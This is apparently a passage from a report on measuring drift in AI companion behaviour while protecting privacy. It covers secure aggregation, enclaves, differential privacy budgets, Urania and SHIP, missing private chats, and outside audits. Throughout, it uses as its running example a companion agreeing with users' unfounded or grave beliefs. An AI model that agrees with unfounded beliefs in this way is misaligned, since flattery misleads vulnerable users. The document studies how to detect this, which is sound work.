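*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system in which each phone sends a single encrypted message. Small committees of phones hold the hints needed to decrypt the total, and the system adds noise to that total. Older versions required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages, which limited their use. Gascón and Raykova say the totals could reveal, among other things, drift in models that run on phones.

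An analyst with only totals cannot resample users to get a margin of error. But each phone can send its user's agreement rate *r* and the square of that rate. From the two sums over *n* users, the operator can calculate

average = Σr / n,

standard error = √[(Σr² / n − average²) / n].

This treats each user, not each turn, as one observation.

Phones can run only fairly small graders, which make more mistakes. The operator also cannot regrade conversations it does not have, so it loses the best defence against a change of grader. And if the companion runs on the operator's servers, the operator already has the conversations, so grading them on the phone protects little.

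For companions that run on servers, a secure enclave may be more useful. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to see. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which phones encrypt their data and only approved programs inside enclaves can obtain the keys. A language model inside an enclave grades each upload, and only noisy totals come out. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) report in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that Google uses the system in its Recorder app, where a small open model sorts transcripts by topic. They say a model in the enclave could also rate an AI feature's output, which is close to what a companion operator would need.

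An attacker may still learn something about the data in an enclave from the length of encrypted data, how long programs run or how they use memory, and Cheu and colleagues do not yet protect against this. Gascón and Raykova combine enclaves with secure aggregation so that a breached enclave would not expose individual data. A companion operator would also have to lock or delete its ordinary logs, because an enclave protects only the copy of the data inside it.

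### Differential privacy

Even a total that nobody can take apart may reveal something about one person when combined with the next day's total. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two sets of data, *x* and *x′*, that are the same except that one contains a certain record and the other does not. A method *M* of producing results is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

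Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The smaller epsilon (ε) is, the less the results can depend on any one record. Delta (δ) is a small allowance, often around one in 100,000, for exceeding the limit that ε sets. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, no result is more than 1.65 times as likely with the woman's record in the data as without it, so a reader of the results can learn very little about whether she is in the data or what her record contains.

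An operator can protect a count of flagged users by adding Laplace noise, whose values become less likely by a factor of e^ε for each unit away from zero. Adding or removing one user changes the count by at most one, so it changes the probability of any published result by at most that factor. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.41/ε, which is 2.8 when ε is 0.5, and it distorts small counts proportionally more than large ones.

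| | Large service | Small cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged users | 1,500 | 3 |
| Ordinary chance variation in the count | 39 | 1.7 |
| Added noise | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Added noise as a share of the count | 0.2% | 94% |

In the large service, the noise is negligible compared with the variation the operator already has to allow for. In the small cohort, the published count might easily be 0 or 6. The same noise would have protected the new member in the earlier example, where the count of distressed users rose from 12 of 40 to 13 of 41.

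This noise gives strong protection but barely changes the measured rates of common behaviours. In the running example, the operator needs 2,300 belief turns per version to detect a rise in agreement from 34% to 38%. With that many turns, adding the noise to the published counts of agreeing and non-agreeing replies makes each rate uncertain by only about another tenth of a percentage point.

#### Adding up a year of releases

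The cost grows when an operator keeps publishing figures about the same people. Under the rule known as basic composition, the epsilons add up. A weekly count with an epsilon of 0.5 gives

52 × 0.5 = 26

over a year. A result could then be about 200 billion times as likely with somebody's data as without it, so the formal guarantee has become almost worthless. This is a worst case, but stricter accounting does not rescue it. A method that Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) use in *SHIP* would reduce the total only to about 23, with δ at one in 100,000.

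An operator that wants a total epsilon of 1 per year could give each week 1/52. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 74, which is acceptable for a count of 1,500 flagged users but not for a cohort of 2,000. If the operator instead published one comparison after each of four updates, with an epsilon of 0.25 each, the standard deviation would be 5.7. A daily dashboard therefore weakens privacy considerably, even if each figure looks harmless. In Google's system, as Cheu and colleagues describe it, the service that holds the decryption keys also records how often the operator has used each upload, and wiping that record would destroy the keys as well.

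The privacy guarantee also depends on whether one record means one conversation or one person. If it covers single conversations at an epsilon of 0.5, someone with 14 conversations in the data has a combined epsilon of 7, and heavy companion users may have hundreds of conversations. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee in Recorder as covering users, with an epsilon of 1, while Cheu and colleagues say it protects a single upload. These descriptions agree only if each user contributes one upload. A companion operator can get the stronger, per-person guarantee by counting each person once, for instance by using one randomly chosen belief turn per user.

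#### Private summaries and tables

Urania uses differential privacy to produce summaries like Clio's. It adds noise when it finds the centres of the clusters and again when it measures their sizes, and it skips clusters that look too small. A model chooses at most five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Another model then writes each cluster's summary from the most common keywords in a noisy count, without seeing any conversations. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if a model fails to follow its instructions.

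Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chats and compared it with an unprotected system. Urania covered 91% of the topics the unprotected system found when no noise was added, 72% at the loosest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest, where the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The parts add up to a total epsilon of about 17 for the loosest setting and 5 for the strictest. Small groups of unusual conversations are probably the most likely to be lost, though the tests could not show which topics disappeared.

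In Annamalai and colleagues' attack, Urania did better than Clio even with very weak privacy settings. At an epsilon of 25, close to the yearly total above, between 15% and 51% of the diseases the attacker extracted with confidence were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. At an epsilon of 50, Urania's figure was 58% to 100%. Google has since applied Urania to real requests for AI images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

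To measure how often the new version agreed with grave beliefs from users in their sixth month, an operator needs a table linking version, situation, tenure and reply. Cluster summaries don't provide this, but SHIP does. A model identifies the attributes needed to answer the analyst's questions, and the system builds categories for each one. It then takes noisy counts of combinations of these categories and generates artificial records with similar counts. Chen and colleagues report that, on public chats, SHIP's answers to factual questions were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best alternative. It still had trouble with long sequences of changing topics, so it may not suit questions about how a companion chat unfolds.

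### When the most private conversations are missing

Noise and encryption can't correct for conversations that never enter the data. OpenAI's replays leave out Temporary Chats, for example, and Google's Recorder analysis includes only people who have switched on "Improve for everyone". People may be most likely to refuse to share data, or to open a temporary chat, when they have something painful to discuss.

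If the share of missing conversations stays constant, the measured rate describes only part of the service but can still reveal drift in that part. A change in the missing share is more dangerous because it can look like drift. Suppose a companion agrees with 50% of unfounded beliefs in private conversations and 30% in others, and private conversations make up a fifth of those counted. The overall rate is 34%. After news of a data breach, half of the private conversations move to temporary chats, which are not counted. The measured rate falls to 32.2%, although the companion has not changed.

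To notice this, an operator should plot the share of users who permit analysis and the share of chats that are temporary beside every behaviour it tracks. A sudden change in either share during the week of an update is a warning. The operator can remove the effect of people changing the setting by repeating the comparison with only those who permitted analysis throughout, but those people may still have moved their most private conversations elsewhere.

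In an A/B test, the operator can compare permission rates between the groups. If each group has 100,000 people, and 70% give permission in one and 69% in the other, the gap is far larger than chance would produce. It suggests that the new version has changed who is willing to share, and the operator should investigate before trusting the difference in replies.

It can also work out how different the missing users would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose 70% of belief turns are available for analysis, and agreement in them rises by four points. For the service as a whole to show no rise, agreement in the other 30% would have to fall by

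0.7 × 4 / 0.3 = 9.3 points.

That is possible but would need an explanation. If only 20% of the turns were available, a one-point fall in the other 80% would be enough, and the operator could conclude little about the whole service.

### What outsiders can check

Users can give an auditor their conversations without the operator's help. Nguyen and colleagues used conversations donated by respondents to an earlier survey of 303 Character.AI and Replika users. Of these, 167 agreed to donate, but 37 sent only screenshots, leaving 130 people with usable transcripts. Only 63 had usable dates, and half of those histories covered no more than a few hours. To protect the donors, the researchers paraphrased the quotations they published.

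Donated transcripts can show that a companion gave a certain kind of reply, and the operator doesn't choose which ones the auditor sees. They are much weaker evidence of drift, because few chat histories will include conversations from both before and after an update, the exports may not name the version, and donors can leave out whatever embarrasses them. An auditor could get better evidence by recruiting users before an expected update and asking them for dated exports a month after it.

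Public collections such as WildChat cannot show how an operator's current system is behaving, but they are useful for testing a method because anyone can repeat the analysis and read the conversations behind it. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), outside researchers tried their questions on WildChat before Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations. Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the Claude conversations.

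The pilot gave teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR results from about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and details that might help people break its rules. The teams were free to publish unwelcome findings. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release, so it could compare usage in the two periods. METR was using data from Claude Code, a programming tool, to study productivity, but an auditor of a companion could use the same design.

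The teams chose the questions, but Anthropic drew the samples, ran the analysis and reviewed every cluster. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. It also removed one question from the Oxford study that it suspected was badly worded. The researchers could analyse what they received, but could not independently confirm that the sample was complete or the labels correct.

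An auditor working inside the company with access to the logs could check more. The auditor could draw a random sample, run a frozen grader on conversations from before and after an update, and compare the result with the operator's figure. Records of who had refused analysis would show how much data was missing. The auditor could also have people check the labels on conversations whose users had agreed to human review, and replay the old and new versions with users' real memories and personas. But the auditor would be another person with access to private material, and outsiders would have to trust the auditor's report.

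An enclave could reduce the need for that trust. In the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, anyone can check from public records which programs may process the data and how much noise they must add, even if the operator does not cooperate. The rules that phones check do not specify the question put to the language model, because the privacy guarantee holds for any question. An audit of drift would also require the operator to commit publicly to the question, the grader and the rule for selecting conversations. Otherwise outsiders could confirm that the published rate met the privacy guarantee without knowing what it measured.
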